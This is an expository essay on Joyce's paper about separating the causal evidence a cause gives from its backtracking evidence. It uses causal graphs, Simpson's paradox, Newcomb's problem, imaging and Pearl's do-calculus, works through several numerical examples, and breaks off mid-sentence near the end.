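# Joyce's "Causal Reasoning and Backtracking" and non-backtracking counterfactuals in choice

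## What the paper asks, and the ideas it uses

*Causal reasoning and backtracking*, by James M. Joyce, is a paper on the epistemology of causation, the part of philosophy that studies what people can know about causes and what they can learn from them. Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, published it online in October 2009, and the journal *Philosophical Studies* printed it in 2010. He asks when the occurrence of a cause is evidence that its effect will occur. People often rely on such evidence, as when they expect accidents because the road is icy, or expect a fever to drop because the patient took the drug. Joyce argues that this evidence usually mixes what a cause does with what it is a sign of, and that one can often separate the two.

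The paper bears on choice indirectly, because the probability Joyce isolates is the one that causal decision theory, which Joyce defends in other works, uses to rank acts. It doesn't offer a theory of rational choice or discuss Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle about acts that are signs of good outcomes without causing them.

Joyce asks when learning c gives someone reason to expect e, if that person already believes that one particular event, c, causes another, e. He sets aside how scientists discover causes from correlations and experiments, and how detectives reason from effects back to causes. He also takes no position on what causation is. He thinks the answer to his question is the same whether one understands causation through probabilities, counterfactuals or interventions, so people who disagree about its nature can still agree about how to reason from it.

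### When a cause counts as evidence

The probabilities in the paper are subjective. P(e) is how confident a person is that e is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The conditional probability P(e | c), which Joyce writes with a slash, is the person's probability for e on learning that c is true. It equals the probability that c and e are both true divided by the probability of c. Someone who gives probability 0.3 to rain tomorrow, and 0.24 to both rain and a late train, has a conditional probability of 0.24/0.3 = 0.8 for a late train given rain.

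Joyce adopts an account of evidence on which c is evidence for e if P(e | c) is higher than P(e), and evidence against e if it is lower. The difference between the two probabilities measures how much evidence c provides.

Joyce gives the name "(too) bold conjecture" to the thesis that causes always provide evidence about their effects. On this thesis, anyone convinced that c promotes e should have P(e | c) above P(e), and anyone convinced that c inhibits e should have P(e | c) below P(e). Hans Reichenbach, I. J. Good and Patrick Suppes all held a similar view at some point, that a promoting cause must raise the probability of its effect, but they meant objective probability rather than a person's confidence.

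In Joyce's counterexample, we see a student, Jacob, cramming frantically for an exam. Cramming helps a little, but students often cram because they have not studied beforehand, so seeing Jacob cram is strong evidence that he will do badly.

Some invented figures show how cramming can improve Jacob's chance of passing, whether or not he has studied, and still be evidence that he will fail. Suppose that half the students in his class have studied all term and half have not. One in five of those who studied crams, and four in five of the others do. Cramming raises the chance of passing from 0.90 to 0.95 for a student who has studied, and from 0.30 to 0.40 for one who has not. But four out of five crammers have not studied, so the probability that a crammer passes is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.51, compared with 0.645 for a student about whom one knows nothing. An observer who learns that Jacob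 is cramming should therefore be less confident that he will pass.

Statisticians call reversals like this Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives an example about smoking. Suppose that country people smoke far more than city people, and that city pollution is a stronger cause of lung cancer than smoking. Smokers may then get less lung cancer than non-smokers overall, even though smoking raises the risk in both places. Nancy Cartwright and Brian Skyrms raised this problem for probabilistic theories of causation in 1979 and 1980. Both answered it by comparing like with like, which here means comparing smokers with non-smokers separately in the country and in the city.

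Joyce keeps the idea behind the conjecture. He argues that people cite causes as evidence so often in everyday inference that it would be "a rather spectacular failure of collective rationality" if the practice had no justification. This argument is fairly weak, since people can share bad habits of inference, but it is a good reason to look for a weaker thesis that is true. Joyce's thesis is that causes do raise the probabilities of their effects once one has filtered out whatever they indicate about the past. To defend it, he has to solve what he calls, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the identification problem. This is the problem of splitting P(e | c) − P(e) into a part F(e, c), which c contributes as a cause of e, and a part B(e, c), which c contributes as a sign of other things that bear on e.

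### Paths in a causal graph

Joyce's main tool for the split is the causal graph, a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. No chain of arrows may lead from a variable back to itself. A variable's direct causes are called its parents.

Jacob's case needs only four variables: his study habits, whether he crams, how hard the questions are, and his result.

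- study habits → cramming
- study habits → result
- cramming → result
- difficulty of the questions → result

A front-door path follows the arrows from cause to effect. Here the only one is the arrow from cramming to the result, though a more detailed graph might include intermediate steps, such as what Jacob remembers on the day. A back-door path goes against the arrows from the cause to a common cause, then follows the arrows to the effect, as in cramming ← study habits → result. In Jacob's case, cramming is mildly good news about the exam along the front-door path but very bad news along the back-door path.

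Another route connects cramming to the difficulty of the questions: cramming → result ← difficulty. The result is a collider on this route because both arrows point to it, and it blocks the route as long as the result is unknown. Cramming and easy questions both help a student to pass, but someone who sees Jacob cramming learns nothing about how hard the questions are. Once the observer hears that Jacob studied, crammed and still failed, hard questions become a likely explanation.

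Joyce describes all this as a flow of evidence. When someone who is certain of the arrows but unsure of the facts learns one fact, the probabilities of others go up or down, and each change arrives along a front-door path, a back-door path, or both. The flow is a metaphor, and how literally it can be taken depends on assumptions about the graph that do not always hold. The flow also depends on the observer's beliefs. An observer who thought that only the best students cram would draw a different graph, or put different numbers on the same one, and would take Jacob's cramming as good news along both paths.

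### Two readings of a counterfactual

Joyce takes the word "backtracking" from the philosopher David Lewis, who applied it to counterfactuals, statements about what would be the case if something else were. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) borrows an example about two friends, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack surely would not help. But Jim is too proud to ask for help so soon after a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would be his usual generous self and would help after all.

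The first answer uses the non-backtracking reading, on which we hold fixed everything that Jim's request does not causally influence, including yesterday's quarrel, and suppose that Jim somehow overcomes his pride. The second answer uses backtracking, in which we reason from the request to what must have come before it, and from there to Jack's mood. Lewis thinks either answer can be right, because counterfactuals are vague and context settles which facts to keep. The non-backtracking reading is standard, and people return to it once nothing in the conversation favours the other. Backtracking sounds most natural in English with a phrase like "there would have to have been".

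Lewis does allow the past to differ slightly from what actually happened. A match that lies a foot from the striking surface has to move before it can be struck, so supposing that it is struck now also means supposing that events departed from their actual course shortly beforehand. Everything before that departure stays the same.

Experiments support the idea that context can shift people from one reading to the other. In *Back on track*, Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado asked people questions of the form "Would Dan have died if Bob hadn't shot?" The answers depended on whether people were also asked what would have caused Bob not to shoot. Drawing attention to the causes of a supposed event can lead people to revise those causes. Ordinary usage alone therefore cannot settle which reading a person should use when deciding what to do.

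A fall in air pressure makes the mercury in a barometer drop and later brings a storm. Someone who backtracks can argue that if the mercury had not dropped, the pressure would not have fallen, and so there would have been no storm. This makes the storm seem to depend on the barometer. Lewis analyses causation in terms of counterfactuals, so he has to exclude such reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that he does this by admitting only non-backtracking counterfactuals, on which the pressure would still have fallen if the mercury had not dropped.

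The barometer's link to the storm is a back-door path, and Joyce treats Lewis's "backtracking" and Pearl's "back-door" as two names for one kind of reasoning. Jacob's observer infers weeks of idleness from the fact that he is cramming, while the person who imagines Jim asking for help supposes something contrary to fact. Both reason from an event back to its causes and then forward to something else.

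### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

The same route causes trouble when the event is an act that someone has yet to choose. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969. An agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and the closed box contains the million only if the forecast was one-boxing.

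| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the forecast was. But an agent has excellent evidence that the million is there if she one-boxes and that it is not if she two-boxes.

On both evidential and causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Evidential decision theory uses conditional probabilities and recommends one-boxing, while causal decision theory uses causal probabilities and recommends two-boxing. A causal probability, P_c(e), is the probability of e when one supposes c only as a cause and ignores what c indicates about its own past. Since the choice cannot change what is already in the box,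 supposing it in this way does not change the probability that the million is there.

In a causal graph, the agent's state of mind before the forecast is a natural candidate for the common cause of the forecast and the choice. All the evidence that the choice gives about the contents of the closed box then comes through the back-door path via that common cause. Unlike Jacob's cramming, which has at least some effect on his result, one-boxing has no effect on whether the box contains money.

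Less fanciful cases have the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a woman, Cheryl, with an occasional potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. The deficiency tends to make her eat bananas, which she likes, and to give her migraines. It has a probability of 0.2. The probability that she eats a banana is 0.9 when she has the deficiency and 0.1 when she doesn't, and the same figures apply to a migraine. A banana is worth 1 unit to her and a migraine is worth −20.

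The probability that Cheryl gets a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana and about 0.12 given that she does not. Under evidential decision theory in its simplest form, eating therefore scores about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so she should abstain. But because the banana does not cause the migraine, causal decision theory puts the probability of a migraine at 0.26 whether or not she eats it. Eating then scores −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, so she should eat it. Many people who feel torn over Newcomb's problem find this case easy, though a defender of evidential decision theory can ask whether Cheryl, once she deliberates about the banana, should still regard her choice as a symptom.

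### Where the paper comes from

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce's earlier book, *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), contains a very general representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected value. The theorem yields causal or evidential decision theory depending on which kind of probability one uses. The causal version therefore depends heavily on what causal probabilities are. "Causal Reasoning and Backtracking" discusses them at length, although it is not presented as a sequel.

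Joyce had the title and most of the plan by 2002, when he gave a talk called *Causal Reasoning and Backtracking* to the logic and philosophy of science colloquium at the University of California, Irvine (Joyce 2002). He aimed to separate the direct evidence that causes give for their effects from the backtracking evidence, using methods from Pearl's *Causality* and from *Causation, Prediction and Search* by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. According to the abstract, he planned to use Pearl's method without Pearl's view of causation, and to cover the limits of causal graphs at the end, "if time allows". In the published paper, he discusses those limits at greater length. He also retracts a passage in his 1999 book about imaging, a technique for working out probabilities under a counterfactual supposition.

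Joyce takes his graphs from Pearl but credits his general approach to Skyrms, particularly *Causal Necessity* (1980) and *Pragmatics and Empiricism* (1984). Skyrms held that a rational person's view of how strongly c influences e is reflected in a weighted average of probabilities of e. Each is the probability of e given c and one possible combination of the background factors that matter to e and that c does not affect. Its weight is how probable that combination was before any news of c. In Jacob's case, the background factor is whether he has studied, and the weights are the probabilities an observer would assign before seeing him cramming.

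## How Joyce separates causal evidence from backtracking evidence

The probabilities of c and e alone are not enough to solve the Identification Problem. Suppose two observers agree that 64.5% of Jacob's class will pass, but only 51% of those who cram will. One thinks cramming lowers students' chances by exhausting them. The other thinks cramming helps a little, but that mostly idle students cram. When they see Jacob cramming, both lower their probability that he will pass by 0.135. The observer who blames exhaustion should count the whole drop as F, the causal part of the evidence. The observer who blames idleness should count more than the whole drop as B, the backtracking part, because this observer thinks cramming itself slightly raises Jacob's chances.

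Joyce therefore makes F and B depend on a person's beliefs about other variables too. He begins with a special case in which the person's causal graph satisfies two assumptions.

### Two assumptions and three constraints

Sufficiency is the assumption that if two variables are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. This assumption does not cover correlations that appear only once someone knows the value of a collider, such as Jacob's result.

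Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes. Someone who already knows whether Jacob has studied therefore learns nothing more about his past or the questions from seeing him cram.

Whether a graph meets the Markov condition depends on what it leaves out. Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, cites Pearl's theorem that the condition holds in a graph without loops if the factors the model takes as given are probabilistically independent. An observer who drew only cramming → result would leave out study habits, which affect both variables. All the evidence that Jacob's cramming gives of a bad result would then look causal.

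In a graph that meets both assumptions, whatever c indicates about the past goes through c's direct causes. Joyce derives three constraints on F and B:

- If e is an effect of c, and the person already knows c's direct causes, then B(e, c) = 0 and F(e, c) = P(e | c) − P(e).
- If e is not an effect of c, then F(e, c) = 0 and B(e, c) = P(e | c) − P(e).
- In every case, F(e, c) + B(e, c) = P(e | c) − P(e).

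In the barometer and storm example, all the evidence is backtracking evidence. The difficult cases are those like Jacob's, where c does cause e and the person does not know what led to c.

### Deriving F and B

For these cases Joyce uses a method that Pearl calls adjustment for direct causes. Let v stand for one possible combination of values of c's direct causes. P(e | c, v) is then the person's probability for e on learning both c and v. Once she knows v, c can reveal nothing more about its own past, so any further difference that c makes to her confidence in e is causal. Since she does not in fact know v, she averages over the possibilities, giving each the probability it had before any news of c:

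P_c(e) = Σ_v P(v) × P(e | c, v)

The ordinary conditional probability is an average of the same numbers with different weights:

P(e | c) = Σ_v P(v | c) × P(e | c, v)

Replacing P(v | c) with P(v) removes the backtracking. In Jacob's case, P(e | c) gives a weight of 0.2 to his having studied and 0.8 to his not having studied. P_c(e) gives each a weight of 0.5, which raises the probability that he passes from 0.51 to 0.675.

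This is still a probability, whereas F should measure a change in probability, so Joyce needs a baseline to subtract. He uses the average of the causal probabilities over all the possible values of the cause, weighted by how likely each value is:

F(e, c) = P_c(e) − Σ_c′ P(c′) × P_c′(e)

B(e, c) = [P(e | c) − P(e)] − F(e, c)

If the only possibilities are that the cause occurs or does not, F simplifies to P(not-c) × [P_c(e) − P_not-c(e)]. Unless the person is already certain of c, F is positive exactly when e is more probable on causally supposing c than on causally supposing not-c. This gives Joyce the weaker thesis he wanted in place of the bold conjecture. For Jacob, F is 0.5 × (0.675 − 0.60) = 0.0375 and B is −0.1725, which add up to the drop of 0.135.

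Joyce rejects the obvious baseline, P(e), because it already includes causal evidence. Someone who thinks that c promotes e, and that c is likely, will be confident of e partly for that reason. Subtracting P(e) would therefore remove much of the evidence that c provides as a cause.

This explanation is incomplete, since Joyce's baseline also rises as a promoting cause becomes more likely. The two baselines differ because P(e) also reflects any tendency of c to occur where it most raises or lowers the chance of e. In Jacob's class, the idle students gain more from cramming and also cram more often, so the pass rate is 0.645, while Joyce's baseline is 0.6375. Subtracting the pass rate would give 0.03 instead of 0.0375, which understates the causal evidence by a fifth. P_c(e) − P(e) also satisfies the three constraints, so they don't rule it out. The argument for Joyce's baseline is that it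 keeps the correlation between a cause and its own causes out of both terms of the subtraction.

Written out in full, B shows where that correlation goes:

B(e, c) = Σ_v [P(v | c) − P(v)] × P(e | c, v) − Σ_c′ Σ_v [P(c′, v) − P(c′) × P(v)] × P(e | c′, v)

Both sums are zero when the cause is uncorrelated with its direct causes. (The formula printed in the paper has P(e | c) where the first sum needs P(v | c).)

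### Supposing without intervening

Pearl writes P_c(e) as P(e | do(c)) and interprets it as the probability of e after an intervention that makes c happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a "surgical" change that replaces the usual causes of c, affects e only through c, and is not itself caused by anything that affects e by another route. Setting a barometer's needle with a randomising device is an intervention, but setting it to match the measured air pressure is not, because the reading is still a sign of the weather.

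This view has much in its favour because it connects causal claims with controlled experiments, which are among the best ways to test them. It also explains why backtracking stops, since the usual causes of c no longer help produce it.

Interventionists can also answer the complaint that many causes are beyond human control. Natural processes can count as interventions, and an intervention need not be feasible. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although there may be no physically possible way to change its pull without also affecting the tides by another route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports James Woodward's argument that this causal claim is still legitimate, because Newtonian physics lets us work out what would happen to the tides if only the pull changed.

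Joyce accepts that Pearl's formula removes backtracking and that interventions need not be feasible or involve people, but he objects to making the formula depend on interventions. Someone who learns that an intervention has brought about c can adopt P_c(e) as her actual confidence in e only if she can ignore both the usual history of c and the history of the intervention. People can rarely ignore both, even with everyday causes. For example, if a teacher orders Jacob to cram, an observer may suspect that the teacher knows how little Jacob has studied.

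Joyce treats the formula as a rule for supposing. One can suppose c as both a cause and a sign of other things, only as a sign, or only as a cause. To suppose it only as a cause, one keeps the probabilities of c's direct causes fixed, adds c, and works out how probable e becomes. A person can do this even if she is sure that c never happens without revealing something about its past. P_c(e) measures how far P(e | c) rests on front-door reasoning, and it need not match any confidence in e that she will ever have.

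The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* summarises a related argument by Alexander Reutlinger. He thinks that simply setting a variable to a value, by something like Lewis's small departures from actual history, explains causal claims at least as well as Woodward's more demanding notion of an intervention.

Pearl's later work comes close to Joyce's position. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman questioned whether obesity has a well-defined effect on mortality, since the result may depend on whether people change their weight through diet or exercise. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl replies that do(obesity) describes a "virtual intervention", which leaves everything else intact and does not depend on any particular method.

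In *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, Pearl (2019) argues that such quantities are useful even when nobody can manipulate the variable directly. For instance, if smoking had no effect on cancer, taxing cigarettes could not reduce cancer rates. Researchers can also test these quantities indirectly, by randomising something they can control and comparing the outcome with what the causal model implies. Pearl and Joyce are both willing to use the formula where no feasible intervention exists, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about how to describe it.

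Pearl sees a danger in suppositions that are not tied to physical actions. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, he imagines diners who, after a terrible meal, wish they had asked their taxi driver for either of the other two restaurants in town. Drivers take 80% of customers to restaurant 1, where the diners ate, and 10% each to restaurants 2 and 3, so the two alternatives seem equally likely.

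But suppose that one driver in ten always goes to restaurant 3, while the other nine go to restaurant 1 eight times out of nine and to restaurant 2 the rest of the time. If customers rule out restaurant 1 and the drivers otherwise keep to their preferences, nine drivers in ten will go to restaurant 2. The diners' wish does not specify how the driver would choose, so we can't say how probable a good meal would be if it came true without a further assumption. Joyce's formula for F mostly avoids this problem because it averages over suppositions that each give the cause one definite value.

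### Skyrms's partition and the drug trial

A philosopher who prefers to do without interventions can reach P_c(e) through Skyrms's weighted average:

P_c(e) = Σ_k P(k) × P(e | c, k)

Here k ranges over a partition, a set of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. Each hypothesis specifies one combination of Skyrms's background factors, which he described as "the factors outside our influence at the time of decision" that bear on the results of our acts. Gallow notes in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that Skyrms chose this approach partly because he found ordinary counterfactuals ambiguous.

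Skyrms's hypotheses usually cover more than c's direct causes. The exam's difficulty affects Jacob's result, so it belongs in the partition even though it does not cause him to cram. Including it does not change P_c(e) if the graph meets Joyce's two assumptions. Among students with the same study habits, those who cram and those who don't are equally likely to face hard questions, so averaging over the difficulty still gives P(e | c, v).

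But a partition that leaves out a relevant factor can give the wrong answer. Joyce illustrates this with an invented trial of a drug, c, that may relieve a patient's symptoms, e. The patients fall into three age groups, and each figure below is a percentage of all the patients.

| Age | Drug, relief | No drug, relief | Drug, no relief | No drug, no relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
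| 25 to 65 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Over 65 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Across all ages, P(e) is 0.55 and P(e | c) is 34/60, or about 0.567. Learning that a patient took the drug is therefore slightly good news, because it raises the probability of e by about 0.017.

A geriatrician might divide the patients only into those over 65 and everyone else. On this division the drug makes no difference, since 60% of the younger patients and 40% of the elderly get relief with or without it.

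A general practitioner who keeps all three groups sees something different. Among the youngest patients, 25% of those who take the drug get relief, compared with 67% of those who don't. In the middle group the figures are 83% and 50%, and among the elderly they are still 40% and 40%. (Joyce compares the 25% with an overall rate of 0.5 for the youngest group, P(e | b1) in his notation, but his table gives 15/35, or about 0.43. The drug looks harmful to them either way.)

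Joyce does not print F and B for this example, but they follow from his table. With three age groups:

- P_c(e) = 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.833 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.521
- P_not-c(e) = 0.35 × 0.667 + 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.533

Since 60% of the patients take the drug, the baseline is 0.6 × 0.521 + 0.4 × 0.533 = 0.526. Then F = 0.521 − 0.526 = −0.005, and B = 0.017 + 0.005 = 0.022. With the two younger groups merged, P_c(e) and P_not-c(e) are both 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55.

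| | Three age groups | Younger groups merged |
|---|---|---|
| P_c(e) | 0.521 | 0.55 |
| F(e, c) | −0.005 | 0 |
| B(e, c) | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| P(e \| c) − P(e) | 0.017 | 0.017 |

On the finer division, the drug does slightly more harm than good on average. Taking it is good news only because elderly patients, who do worse than average, are less likely to take it. They make up a quarter of all patients but only a sixth of those on the drug.

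Joyce argues that we need causal knowledge to tell which division is right. Suppose the drug brings a blood protein to a fixed level, and more of the protein makes the symptoms worse. If young patients naturally have less than that level, middle-aged patients more, and elderly patients about the same, then the drug will harm the young, help the middle-aged and do nothing for the elderly, so the three-way division is correct. If the drug's mechanism has nothing to do with any difference between young and middle-aged patients, Joyce prefers the two-way division.

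Anyone who merges the groups still has to explain why the drug relieved 25% of the young patients who took it but 83% of the middle-aged ones. The difference may be an accident of the sample. If it comes from another causal factor that is correlated with age, that factor belongs in the partition. Gallow proves that refining a partition doesn't change the value of an act when each hypothesis, together with the act, already fixes the objective chances of the outcomes and the agent's probabilities match those chances. The merged group cannot meet that condition if the drug works differently in the young and the middle-aged.

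Joyce concludes that interventionist, counterfactual and probabilistic theories all give the same F and B if they describe the causal situation correctly. His drug example shows that this condition is hard to meet. He says the figures come from random trials, and that age and treatment neither affect each other nor share a common cause. Yet in his table, 57% of the young patients took the drug, compared with 75% of the middle-aged and 40% of the elderly.

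If the correlation between age and treatment has no causal explanation, treatment has no direct causes in the graph to adjust for. Pearl's formula then leaves the probability of relief at 0.567 and counts the whole 0.017 as F, while Skyrms's formula with three age groups gives an F of −0.005. The two formulas agree if doctors considered age when prescribing, because age is then a direct cause of treatment. Otherwise the correlation violates Sufficiency, and Joyce uses imaging for such cases.

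## The case for non-backtracking counterfactuals in choice

Lewis introduced imaging to work out how confident someone should be about what would happen if c were true. Imaging represents a person's confidence as probability spread over possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Imaging on c moves the probability of each world where c is false to the most similar world where c is true. Worlds where c is already true keep their probability and may gain some.

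Imaging can give different results from conditional probability. Eva and Hartmann, in *Imaging Uncertainty* (2017), repeat an example from Lewis in which three worlds each have a probability of 1/3. Suppose c is true only in worlds 1 and 2, and world 3 is more like world 2 than world 1. Conditional probability gives worlds 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each, while imaging moves world 3's probability to world 2, giving them 1/3 and 2/3. Both methods can be seen as making the smallest possible change, since conditional probability keeps the proportions among the c-worlds and imaging moves no probability further than necessary.

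Schwarz's *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance* gives an everyday case. If the government had not bailed out the banks, some would probably have failed. But suppose we learned that the bailout never happened and that officials only made everyone believe it had. We wouldn't conclude that the banks had failed, because we know they survived.

Often no single world is the most similar to a given one. For example, a world where nobody tosses a coin is about as similar to worlds where it lands heads as to worlds where it lands tails. Peter Gärdenfors therefore let a world's probability be divided among several others. As Schwarz points out, this leaves the shares largely unspecified. With suitable shares, imaging gives exactly the ordinary conditional probability, including its backtracking.

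### Joyce's change of mind

In his 1999 book, Joyce suggested dividing a world's probability equally among the most similar worlds. He retracts this in the 2010 paper ("I wish I had those lines back") and instead divides the probability in proportion to how probable those worlds already were.

Suppose that a world where nobody tosses a bent coin has probability 0.2. Two worlds are equally similar to it, one where the coin lands heads, with probability 0.3, and one where it lands tails, with probability 0.1. (Other worlds, which don't matter here, have the remaining 0.4.) If we suppose the coin is tossed and split the 0.2 equally between these two worlds, each gains 0.1, and heads goes from three times as likely as tails to only twice as likely. Joyce's new rule adds 0.15 to heads and 0.05 to tails, which keeps the ratio at three to one. He argues that someone who merely supposes a toss has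 no new evidence about how the coin lands, and so has no reason to change that ratio.

The equal-shares rule would be especially awkward in a theory of choice. The less likely someone thought she was to toss the coin, the more probability the rule would split evenly, and the closer her causal probability of heads would come to one half. What she expected from tossing the coin would then depend on how likely she thought she was to toss it.

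If w[c] is the set of c-worlds most similar to w, Joyce's new rule is:

P_c(e) = Σ_w P(w) × P(e | w[c])

This rule conflicts with a theorem of Gärdenfors's, according to which general imaging is the only method that moves each world's probability to the most similar c-worlds and also preserves mixtures. A method preserves mixtures if someone who averages two experts' probabilities gets the same answer whether she averages before or after supposing c. Joyce points out that the proof tacitly assumes that the shares don't depend on how probable the receiving worlds were beforehand. He rejects this assumption, and his rule doesn't always preserve mixtures. This is a weak objection to the rule, because ordinary conditional probability doesn't always preserve them either.

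Eva and Hartmann found an advantage of the new rule. They require that someone who becomes more confident in the premises of a valid argument not become less confident in its conclusion. Because the premises may remain uncertain, they image once on the premises being true and once on their being false, then average the results using the person's new probabilities. They proved that no imaging rule always meets this requirement if its shares don't depend on prior probabilities.

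In the argument from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", suppose the probability is 0.1 that A and B are both true, 0.05 that only A is, 0.8 that only B is, and 0.05 that neither is. The premises are both true only when A and B are, and the most similar worlds where the premises fail are those where only A or only B is true. If the probability of the premises rises from 0.10 to 0.11, splitting probability equally between those worlds lowers the probability of B from 0.90 to 0.867. Joyce's rule raises it to 0.906, and Eva and Hartmann proved that his rule never lowers the conclusion's probability in this kind of case.

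They also state a more general theorem, which is too strong. On this theorem, Joyce's rule meets the requirement if, for every world where the premises are true, the conclusion is true in at least one of the most similar worlds where they are false. But suppose the premises are true in a world with probability 0.1, and the two most similar worlds where they are false also have probability 0.1 each. The conclusion is true in only one of those two and in a less similar world with probability 0.7. Raising the probability of the premises to 0.11 then lowers that of the conclusion from 0.90 to 0.867, even on Joyce's rule. (In the proof, they overlook that one of the terms changes with the probabilities being varied.) The new rule still does better than equal shares, and causal decision theory doesn't need the general result, since it involves supposing each act with certainty.

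### Similarity and causes

Joyce's rule of sharing out probability in proportion to prior probability does not by itself stop backtracking. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Its owner tosses it 80% of the time if it has two heads and 20% of the time if it has two tails, so a toss is evidence that the coin has two heads. If all worlds with a toss count as equally similar to each world without one, Joyce's rule gives heads a probability of 0.8, the same as the conditional probability. If the most similar worlds must contain the same coin, the rule gives 0.5, the right answer to the causal question.

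Joyce therefore uses causal facts to decide which worlds are similar. He groups worlds that agree on all of Skyrms's background factors, which c does not influence. The probability of each world without c then moves to the c-worlds in its group, so Joyce's rule becomes Skyrms's weighted average. The result also agrees with Pearl's adjustment for direct causes whenever Sufficiency and the Markov condition hold. Pearl had already noticed that his formula is equivalent to imaging if worlds count as equally similar when they agree on c's direct causes. Joyce holds more factors fixed because direct causes are enough only if the Markov condition holds. That condition depends partly on a person's probabilities, and he thinks similarity between worlds should not.

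This account of similarity relies on causal notions, so Lewis could not use it to analyse causation in terms of counterfactuals. It can still work in a theory of choice, because an agent deciding what to do can start from the causal beliefs she already has.

### A correlation with no common cause

Joyce uses Berkson's paradox to show what imaging can add. Suppose teaching evaluations depend only on a professor's looks and sense of humour, which are unrelated in the general population. A dean replaces the members of a philosophy department with people who are good-looking, witty or both. Within the new department, good looks become a sign of a poor sense of humour, because almost anyone who lacked one quality needed the other to get hired. We then learn that Joe, one of the new professors, is handsome.

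Some invented figures, in which a few professors with neither quality get through, show the effect.

| | Probability | Chance of good evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Handsome and witty | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Handsome only | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Witty only | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Before we learn about Joe's looks, the probability that he gets good evaluations, P(e), is 0.58. Afterwards, P(e | c) is 0.70, an increase of 0.12. But the news also lowers the probability that he is witty from 0.6 to 0.5. To remove this effect, Joyce counts worlds as similar if they agree on whether Joe is witty, and so keeps that probability at 0.6:

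- P_c(e) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74
- P_not-c(e) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34
- F(e, c) = 0.4 × (0.74 − 0.34) = 0.16
- B(e, c) = 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04

Joe's looks are better evidence of good evaluations than the 0.12 increase suggests, because what they indicate about his wit partly hides their causal contribution.

Interventionists seem able to handle this case, although Joyce thinks they have nothing to say about it because looks and wit have no common cause to adjust for. They can add hiring to the graph as a collider between looks and wit, condition on Joe's having been hired, and then vary his looks while holding fixed the resulting probability that he is witty. This also gives 0.74. The example still shows that imaging can separate F from B without a common cause, provided one knows what to hold fixed.

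### From evidence to choice

"Causal Reasoning and Backtracking" doesn't specify which part of the evidence should guide choice. Someone could accept the split into F and B and still think an agent should count both.

The two theories often agree about what to do. An observer who sees Jacob cramming gives him a 0.51 chance of passing, compared with 0.78 if he were not cramming. But Jacob knows whether he has studied, so for him B is zero and cramming improves his chances on either theory. The theories disagree only if an agent's choice still gives her evidence about causes she cannot influence.

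In a May 1972 letter to Lewis, published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), Robert Stalnaker proposed using counterfactuals for such cases. He argued that deliberating means comparing what will happen if one acts with what would happen if one did something else, and that "only an ostrich" would choose an act merely because it is a good sign.

Stalnaker also saw that the dependence between an act and an outcome can have a causal part and a non-causal part, which may reinforce each other or cancel out. He imagines a man who thinks two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer are equally likely. Either smoking causes cancer, or a genetic disposition to cancer goes with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. Suppose cancer is 20 percentage points more common among smokers on either explanation. The man's conditional probability of cancer is then 0.20 higher if he smokes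 than if he doesn't, but his causal probability is only 0.10 higher, because smoking causes cancer on only one of the explanations.

Gibbard and Harper, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), developed Stalnaker's proposal. They argue that someone facing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. If V(o) is the value of outcome o, and a □→ o means "if I did a, o would happen", the expected value of an act is:

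U(a) = Σ_o P(a □→ o) × V(o)

This formula works only if there is a definite fact about what each act would lead to. Gallow illustrates the problem with a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, both "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" have a probability of zero. The bet then has an expected value of zero under the formula, which wrongly makes it permissible to take.

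Lewis and Skyrms avoid this by averaging over hypotheses, K, that can specify the chances an act would give to each outcome:

U(a) = Σ_K P(K) × V(a, K)

For Lewis, each K describes how everything the agent cares about does or does not depend causally on what she does now. For Skyrms, it describes the relevant factors outside her influence. On either version, the bet is worth −$99.50.

Joyce's 1999 version uses imaging and can apply even if there is no fact about what the chances would be. Here P_a(w) is the probability of world w after imaging on the act:

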